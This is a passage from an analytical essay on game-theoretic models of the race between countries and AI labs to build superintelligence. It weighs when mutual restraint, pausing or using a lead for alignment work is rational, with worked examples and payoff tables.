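"Trust" here means how likely the rival must be to hold back for holding back to be the best choice. When the risk is just above the threshold, an agreement is stable only if each side is practically certain that the other will hold back. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the lab leaders' own estimates. If they think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is exactly at the threshold, where any doubt about China would be enough to make them race. The conclusion is much more secure if they think doom is 99 times as bad.

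The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so fear of defeat can never turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more each side must trust the other to hold back. If the risk of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed rises from 44% when losing is as bad as winning is good to 67% when losing is four times as bad. Ash's fear of defeat therefore remains a reason to race for anyone who doubts the other side.

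### Pausing while a rival races

In both of these models, a side that expects its rival to race should race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can make a state pause even when it expects its rival to race. In this model, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W (a fraction here) is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. If W is 1, defeat is worth zero, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than domination by the rival.

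In the model, a state that races builds a safe system with probability *s*, set at 0.85 in the main version, and a state that pauses always builds a safe one. "Pausing" here means careful development, since one of the two states still gets superintelligence eventually. Racing gives a speed bonus of B = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the randomness of the contest. If two states are equally capable and only one races, the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−B)).

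If the states are equally capable, a mutual pause is stable when

C > W(1 − e^(−B)) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

and a state should pause even against a racing rival when

C > *s*W(e^B − 1) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

The table shows both thresholds with W at 1. The value of σ is 0.1 in the first two rows and higher in the third, to keep the speed bonus at 1.5.

| Racer's failure risk (1 − *s*) | Speed bonus (B) | Racer's chance of beating a pauser | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing against a racer is best if C is above |
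|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | about 0 | 73 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 82% | −0.2 | 0.7 |

With a failure risk of 15%, only racing is stable if C is below 1.6, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

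Greater risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. When racing has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, neither of two pausing states has a reason to start racing, even if a catastrophe would be no worse than defeat. But if the extra risk also brings extra speed, pausing alone achieves very little, because a state that pauses while its rival races reduces the risk only through its own chance of winning safely. In the first row, its pause cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. In the second row, the racer nearly always wins, so the pause cuts the risk only from 50% to 49.7%, and a catastrophe would have to be extraordinarily bad to justify pausing. If the speed bonus stays at 1.5, the pause cuts the risk from 50% to 41%, and a C of 0.7 is enough.

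Alignment can be hard because the risk of failure is high or because safety work slows a project down, and these have different effects in the results. A high failure risk favours restraint in every row. A high safety tax makes it much harder to hold back alone, because a careless rival can get far ahead. A government that says alignment is hard because careful projects are slow therefore has a good reason to want an agreement but a poor reason to pause without one.

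The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to win. With a 15% failure risk and σ at 0.1, the formulas for unequal states give these ranges of C.

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Only racing is stable | Mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Only a mutual pause is stable |
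|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A moderate lead can help make mutual restraint stable. At 73%, a leader that estimates C to be above 4.3 will pause whatever the laggard does, and once the leader has paused, the laggard prefers to pause too.

The model treats pausing as perfectly safe, which relies on the doubtful assumption that careful development always solves alignment. If a pause still left a 5% risk and the speed bonus stayed the same, a mutual pause would need a C of 2.7 instead of 1.6. The model's σ roughly represents the amount of luck in the race, because one of the two states always wins in the formulas. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that this uncertainty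 favours a moratorium. More luck does favour pausing, because it reduces the advantage of cutting corners.

They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the safety institutes that several countries have since founded, and opinion polls. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether C is above 1.6. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the group is more careful and treats whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold as a separate question.

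### Is the rival's racing a choice or a given?

In Tan's race, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision. The same thing happens in half of the RAND model's table. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whether *c* is 10 or 30, because the country bears the shared cost either way. The cost matters only if the rival might hold back. If a country thinks its rival will stay at baseline with probability *p*, it should do the same when

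*p* × *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B)

A country that accelerates gets its head start whatever the rival does, but it adds the shared cost only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Tan's model uses the same algebra but in effect sets *p*, the chance that the rival would have held back, at zero, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify restraint. With *p* at 10%, a *c* of more than 200 is enough to justify it in the earlier example.

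Whether a developer should assume its rival will race regardless depends partly on how quickly both can still change pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest possible pace of development. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's development lowers them at a rate of β.

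If the yearly risk beyond the line is constant, the firms' behaviour depends on two cutoffs. The firms race if the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). If it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. If α is 20% a year, β is 15% and safety research moves at 60% of full speed, the cutoffs are 2% and 8% a year.

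Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm slows down even if its rival never will. Only the leader's capability creates danger in this model, so slowing down gives it a period of safety until the rival catches up. In the RAND model, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gains no safety, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however great the harm. It would be useful to know which assumption is closer to the truth. A leader can reduce the danger alone, at least for a while, if most of the danger comes from the single most capable system, but not if any hasty project near the frontier is dangerous.

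Slow safety research makes restraint harder to sustain here. If it moves at 10% of full speed instead of 60%, the cutoffs rise to 4.5% and 18%, because a firm that waits for it gives up more growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain, even though it reduces the danger of getting far ahead, at least when risk rises no more than proportionally with distance from the line. "Hard alignment" therefore often combines a belief that favors restraint, that failure is likely, with one that weakens it, that safety research is slow. Funding safety research could make an agreement easier to keep as well as making the systems safer.

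Catalini and colleagues model the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma that drives safety down to the lowest workable level. They assume that governments value relative capability over absolute safety, since defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a future one. In the RAND model, this amounts to giving *c* very little weight. The assumption may be accurate for some governments, but it means the dilemma depends on their current beliefs and priorities, which could change.

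### Trust and detection

Even when mutual restraint is stable, the players may not reach it. In the RAND model, mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium too, and in Papenhausen's model it is one at any failure risk below 100%. In the other two models, racing stops being stable above a certain level of danger, but in the first row of the table for evenly matched states, that level is more than five times the level at which a mutual pause becomes possible.

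Promising restraint doesn't solve this, because a country has a reason to promise it even if it plans to accelerate. With *c* at 30, a country that accelerates gets 50 if its rival holds back and 30 if its rival accelerates too, so it wants its rival to hold back. In September Amodei called for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. They may well have meant it, but they would have had a reason to say the same thing if they were planning to race.

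Actions that others can observe are better evidence, and Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can depend on how soon rivals see them. In one version of their model, a firm can develop a system internally for a fixed period before its rival finds out. A firm that cheats this way can build a lead that its rival can't close by racing in response. With the illustrative rates above and a total discount rate of 8% (the firms' 3% growth under pacing plus 5%), a disaster risk of 3% a year sustains restraint if secrecy lasts no more than about three years and four months. At a risk of 2.1% a year, the limit is four months. Verification therefore matters most when the risk is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, restraint survives any delay in detection.

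Trust is harder to sustain with more participants. If a country needs to be two-thirds sure that nobody else will accelerate before it holds back, one rival that is 90% likely to hold back is reliable enough. But five such rivals, deciding independently, would all hold back only 59% of the time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

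### Rivals who disagree about the difficulty

The two-country models assume that both sides see the same danger. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both list differing beliefs as a topic for later work, but the RAND payoffs give some idea of what would happen if the two sides disagreed about the danger.

Suppose one country, the pessimist, thinks *c* is 30, and the other, the optimist, thinks it is 10. The optimist accelerates whatever the pessimist does. If the pessimist knows this, it accelerates too, because it expects to get 30 by accelerating and only 10 by holding back. A single optimist can therefore start a race, much as a single optimistic lab can launch a dangerous system.

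Even the optimist would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 60 to it, to mutual acceleration, which is worth 50, but it could get 70 by cheating. A treaty would therefore need a penalty for cheating that lowers the optimist's payoff by more than 10, such as trade sanctions or a cut in its supply of chips. Two pessimists would need only reassurance about each other's restraint. Disagreement about alignment doesn't rule out a treaty, but the treaty would need enforcement as well as verification.

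Doubt about what the other side believes can also be enough to cause a race. Suppose both countries think *c* is 30, but each sees only a 60% chance that the other agrees, and expects the other to accelerate if it disagrees. To hold back, each must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will too, so both accelerate even though they agree about the danger. This is why Abraham and colleagues ask for common knowledge of the risk, meaning that each side knows the other sees it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Two governments that reach the same conclusion in separate classified reports lack this common knowledge because neither sees the other's report.

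The pessimist gains 30 if it can persuade the optimist that *c* is 30 and the two then settle on restraint. A head start is worth only 20, so a government that thinks alignment is hard might do better to spend its next billion on evidence to convince its rival than on going faster. But a warning alone would do little to persuade the rival, because any country that wants to win would like to frighten the other into slowing down. A test that the rival can run on its own models would be far more convincing.

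Evidence about the general danger won't help as much if each side thinks the danger applies mainly to the other. A country may agree that alignment is very hard and still believe that its own engineers will solve it. Tan's saviour premium then applies, and stronger warnings make the country keener to build advanced AI first.

A pessimist may also hold back alone while a less worried rival races. In the evenly matched case that Roussel and colleagues describe, with a 15% failure risk, a state that sets C at 10 pauses whatever its rival does, and a state that sets C at 1 always races. The less worried state then builds superintelligence first 82% of the time, and the pessimist's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. The pessimist still prefers this to racing because it lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost 3 percentage points.

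## What a lead is worth if the leader must still align its system

A developer that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning if it starts level with its rival, but it can still finish first if it starts well ahead. A lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, therefore gives the leader time to spend on safety before anyone overtakes it. It may also give the leader control over the technology, with whatever power that brings.

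Any months the leader spends on alignment are months it can't use to dominate its rivals. If it is nine months ahead and spends six months on alignment, its lead shrinks to three. So people who want a lead for safety and people who want one for power may agree about getting ahead but disagree about how to use the lead.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead

The best-known argument for a wide lead is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, and compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one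 to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

His argument about safety concerns the intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The leader might need to stop for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead to do this, but with a two-month lead, it would be too frightened of its rival to slow down. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation.

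The argument for having a lead is strongest when the lead is treated as insurance, and it doesn't assume that alignment is easy or that the rival will keep its word. A leader can still sign a treaty if one turns out to be possible, and if not, the lead may be the only source of extra time. A country that has fallen behind can neither slow the leader down nor make the leader's system safer.

Fudenberg and Koh give this some formal support. In one equilibrium of their model, the leader keeps advancing until its capability is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. The follower always races. So a selfish leader, particularly a patient one, can find it worthwhile to give up its lead by pausing, but it may do so only after its capability has already reached a dangerous level.

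### When a lead is long enough

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is nine months ahead of a rival that takes no extra precautions and never changes its pace.

| Safety delay needed | Lead left after the delay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | The leader finishes first with a safe system |
| 9 months | None | The rival draws level just as the leader's system is ready |
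| 24 months | None | The rival can launch an unsafe system 15 months before the leader is ready |

The lead is long enough in the first case, but the rival can still launch an unsafe system six months after the leader finishes a safe one, unless the leader stops the rival or shows it how to make its system safe. Sharing that knowledge may be easier than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

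In the second case, safety work uses up the whole lead, so the leader has a safe system but no power to make its rival wait. In the third case, the leader depends on its rival holding back. The lead cuts the wait required from 24 months to 15, but if the rival refuses, the leader must either launch an unsafe system or watch the rival launch one. Even the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for would only just cover the safety work in this case.

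On Tan's curve, too, the extra time is worth most when alignment is moderately hard. If the leader has done two years of safety work and does nine more months, its failure risk falls from 37% to 25% at a learning rate of 0.5. At a rate of 0.02, the risk falls only from 96% to 95%, and at a rate of 5, almost no risk remains after the first two years.

The value of a lead also depends on how the leader got it. If it gained its nine months by skipping six months of safety work, and then uses the whole lead for safety work, it ends up with only three more months of that work than if it had never hurried. If it skipped nine months, it gains nothing, unless safety work done later is more productive. A lead that comes from having more chips doesn't require skipping safety work. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing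 power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

Some precautions would barely reduce such a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce the advantage to about 9.8-fold. A leader with a tenfold advantage could give half its chips to alignment research and still have five times as many as its rival for everything else. This is a good answer to the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, but it helps less if alignment needs 24 months of experiments that extra chips can't shorten.

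### Whether the leader would spend it

A leader that has time to be careful may not use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on firms to race into three parts: discounting, the danger a firm creates for others, and the contest to be first. A secure lead should weaken only the contest. The leader would still be impatient for revenue, and other people would still bear most of the harm if its system failed.

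A government might not be any more careful. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has declared that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Under such a policy, the leader could lower its standards because the most reckless competitor near the frontier had lowered its own.

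The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose it estimates its lead at nine months but sees a one-in-three chance that a secret project is only three months behind. If it pauses for six months, it runs a one-in-three risk of losing its lead. A leader that considers losing intolerable will therefore pause for three months at most, and won't use most of its estimated nine-month lead for safety.

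### Whether rivals would speed up

The example assumed that the rival keeps a steady pace, but people who are behind tend to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The experiment tested volunteers rather than governments, but the result fits the equilibrium described by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the follower never slows down.

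If the rival drops its own precautions and moves 50% faster, it closes a nine-month gap in six months. The leader loses a third of its time for alignment work, and the rival's system becomes more dangerous. A lead is much more useful for safety if the rival doesn't notice it or doesn't mind being behind.

A central disagreement is whether China would react this way. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort whatever Washington did, once it saw from rising AI revenues and capabilities what was at stake. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find that China still doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could change that. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly complains that his story of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

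China's public behaviour is limited evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence, since a government that wanted to get there first would have reason to keep quiet about it. But if there is a fair chance that China isn't racing, an American push for a wider lead could prompt it to become the competitor that the lead was meant to guard against.

### Whether being first brings domination

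How much power a lead gives a developer depends on how far ahead it must be to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that some level gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. But progress may be more continuous, and domination may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If domination takes a six-month lead, a developer that is nine months ahead can spend at most three months of it on safety work before its lead becomes too small.

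A wide lead may be hard to keep. Pushing the frontier forward can get steadily more expensive, while followers can steal the leader's work or copy it, partly by training their own models on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies in 2025 were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, unless American labs became far more secure. A thief that skipped the safety work could then overtake a leader that had paused to do it. A state that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

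Even a leader that keeps its secrets has to turn its ideas into weapons. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, trained forces and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Anthropic's 2026 paper takes the opposite view, that new abilities in targeting or swarm coordination will not spread slowly into military use. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* singles out this view as one of the paper's doubtful assumptions.

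Fearon's main argument is that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. For a first strike, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at once, without being able to test the plan beforehand. The rival could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities in advance. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it. If Fearon is right, losing the AI race could leave a nuclear power with much less wealth and influence without exposing it to conquest.

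Rendall and colleagues reply that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that superintelligence would bring domination.

A leader would have its best chance of domination in a fast intelligence explosion, because most of these obstacles depend on rivals having time to react. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, which might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. In a June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic put the next breakthrough perhaps two years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

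Suppose progress becomes ten times faster once AI systems can do the research, and the rival reaches that point nine months after the leader. By then the leader has made 90 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If the leader pauses for six of those nine months, it has still made 30 months' worth. With a speed-up this large, a leader might use most of its lead for safety work and remain far ahead.

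An intelligence explosion would probably also make alignment harder. The systems researchers were trying to align would change ten times as fast, and a three-month safety delay could easily become a 24-month one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive advantage only if someone in it stays in control of the system, and losing control is more likely when each generation arrives before anyone has understood the last.

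### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work these doubts into a series of payoff tables. Here are one country's payoffs at each step.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
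| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Racing is still weakly dominant at the second and third steps. It stops being dominant only at the fourth, where the game becomes a stag hunt and a country does better by holding back if its rival does the same.

The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the gap between 5 and 3 doesn't measure how much better cooperation is. An advocate of racing could reply that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the last step, and that an agreement nobody can verify should score below 5.

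But the conclusion doesn't depend on the 5. The tables leave out the chance that a country racing alone loses control of its own system. If including that chance lowered the 3 in the third row even slightly, a country would do better to hold back when its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If the danger of extinction pushed the value of mutual racing below 0, a country should hold back even when its rival races.

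### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that entering it is dangerous. The case for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both and draw three consequences from them.

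The first danger is war. If China knows that an American superintelligence would put it at Washington's mercy, it has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. China can keep pace by stealing the results if espionage is possible, but it may attack if it isn't. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, though data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but that would require a close race with no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the comfortable lead he wants is also the one most likely to provoke an attack.

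The second danger is loss of control, because a system that can defeat every army can also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which is when control is hardest, since a gradual advance would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

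The argument about war may be too strong. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Someone who agrees with Fearon can escape much of the trap, but only by giving up most of the prize. The trap shows that the prize and the dangers grow together, but not that the dangers are larger. Whether they are larger depends on how bad it would be to lose.

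### How bad losing would have to be

Losing to an authoritarian rival could be terrible and long-lasting. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose robot soldiers and police always obey and whose lie detectors can expose every dissenter. Coups and uprisings, which have ended many dictatorships, might become impossible. He says his fear doesn't depend on being sure that Western values are right. Nobody knows which values are right, so people need to be able to correct their mistakes, and a permanent regime could take that ability away from everyone.

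Astral Codex Ten expresses less concern about who wins. It argues that China imprisoned Uyghurs because it feared a revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, with almost unlimited wealth to share, would have little reason to oppress anyone. That is a guess about motives, and rulers have often persecuted people who posed no threat to them. A better reason to worry somewhat less about a rival winning is that the leader's own victory could also end in tyranny. If there is a 20% chance of that, and a rival's victory would certainly bring an equally bad tyranny, then beating the rival reduces the expected harm by only 80%.

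Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a purely self-interested state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks its system has a 10% chance of escaping control. If it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If these outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build.

The result can change if domination is less bad than losing control. If China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping, holding back carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and an 18% risk of domination. Building adds 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk and removes 18 of domination risk, so it is justified only if domination is at least 44% (8/18) as bad as the catastrophe.

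The same division works for any race. The table shows how bad domination must be for racing to be worth the added risk, as a percentage of how bad a catastrophic alignment failure would be.

| Failure risk added by racing | Racing cuts the risk of domination by 10 points | By 30 points | By 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 points | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 10 points | 100% | 33% | 17% |
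| 20 points | 200% | 67% | 33% |

If racing would cut the risk of domination by 30 percentage points, someone who thinks a lasting tyranny is a tenth as bad as human extinction should accept at most 3 extra points of risk of alignment failure. A government that regards its own fall as no better than extinction should accept up to 30. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the other extreme during the Manhattan Project, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity. Most people's views probably fall somewhere in between, and their governments may be willing to take much larger risks than they would.

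Aschenbrenner can answer that a leader that actually uses its lead for safety work may lower the overall risk of failure. If so, leading is worthwhile however mild the rival's rule would be. But the extra safety work must remove more danger than the race for the lead created, including any danger from a rival that speeds up in response.

Countries could also reduce each other's fear of losing directly. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was certain to win, then promise China noninterference and a share of the benefits. The same promise would do more good earlier, while fear of defeat was still pushing both countries to take risks. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its word, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when states can't credibly commit not to use AGI for domination.

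## What competition does to safety work

A developer without rivals should usually respond to harder alignment by waiting longer. In the best-known models of an AI race, however, developers take fewer precautions when safety requires more resources, and they can accept a high risk of a disaster that none of them wants. The theory is more developed than the evidence on whether people and companies behave this way, and some of that evidence suggests the opposite.

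### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

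score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity. If the enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

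In this model, all the danger comes from competition, because a team with no rivals would lose nothing by being slow and so would choose complete safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score, capability minus safety level, would be 0.4. The weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would rather have a nearly one-in-five chance of success than let its rival succeed. The stronger team is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. The weaker team can't beat that even with no precautions, so the stronger team wins, with a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team has less reason to gamble, and the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40%.

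Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety level is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap in capability between the two strongest teams.

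The first formula comes from weighing the effects of a small cut in safety. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by its size divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *es*/μ equals 1/*n*.

The table gives the total risk of disaster in some illustrative cases, calculated with their formulas and averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

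| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The parameter μ represents how hard safety is relative to capability, with a lower μ meaning that safety is harder. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. When μ is 4, that point is a quarter of the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams, so a strong team can often take full precautions and still win. When μ is 0.5, the point is twice the gap, and a careful team will almost certainly lose to a careless one. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ the same way in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.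 Making safety harder raises the risk in every column, and teams stop taking precautions altogether as μ approaches zero.

In this model, alignment is hard in the sense that it imposes a safety tax. Any team can make its system perfectly safe if it accepts being slow. The model therefore excludes the possibility that nobody can align a superintelligence at any speed, and it probably understates the danger if nobody can.

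Teams can become less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capabilities assumes it has an average chance of winning, so it has much more to lose by being careless than a team that knows it is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest condition, in which teams know nothing about capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Labs now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, which is much closer to the condition in which all capabilities are public.

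Adding teams raises the risk in the first and third conditions. In the second, it can lower the risk when safety precautions slow a team only a little, because only weak teams then skimp on them, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two when μ is above about 3.8.

Lower enmity always helps, and developers can reduce it. Bova and colleagues add a clause under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, which leaves less to compete for. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with μ at 1 each pledge half the prize, and regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. When capabilities are public, the clause lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 49%. It also raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28, despite the donation, because the firms are much more likely to avoid a disaster. Like Tan's proposal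 to share the prize, this works only if the winner keeps its promise, which may be hard to enforce in court against a company that has just built extremely powerful AI.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest between two states in which the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. Its chance of winning is

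1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the usual constant and *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is low, the result is mostly luck and cutting corners gains little. Given the model's payoffs, two states that know they are equally capable will choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity at 1, they are completely safe at an *m* of 2, where a one-point lead gives an 88% chance of winning. At an *m* of 20, where a lead of a tenth of a point gives the same chance, they choose a safety level of only 0.1.

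This changes the conclusion about whether information makes a race more dangerous. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Armstrong's warning about openness therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead settles the race.

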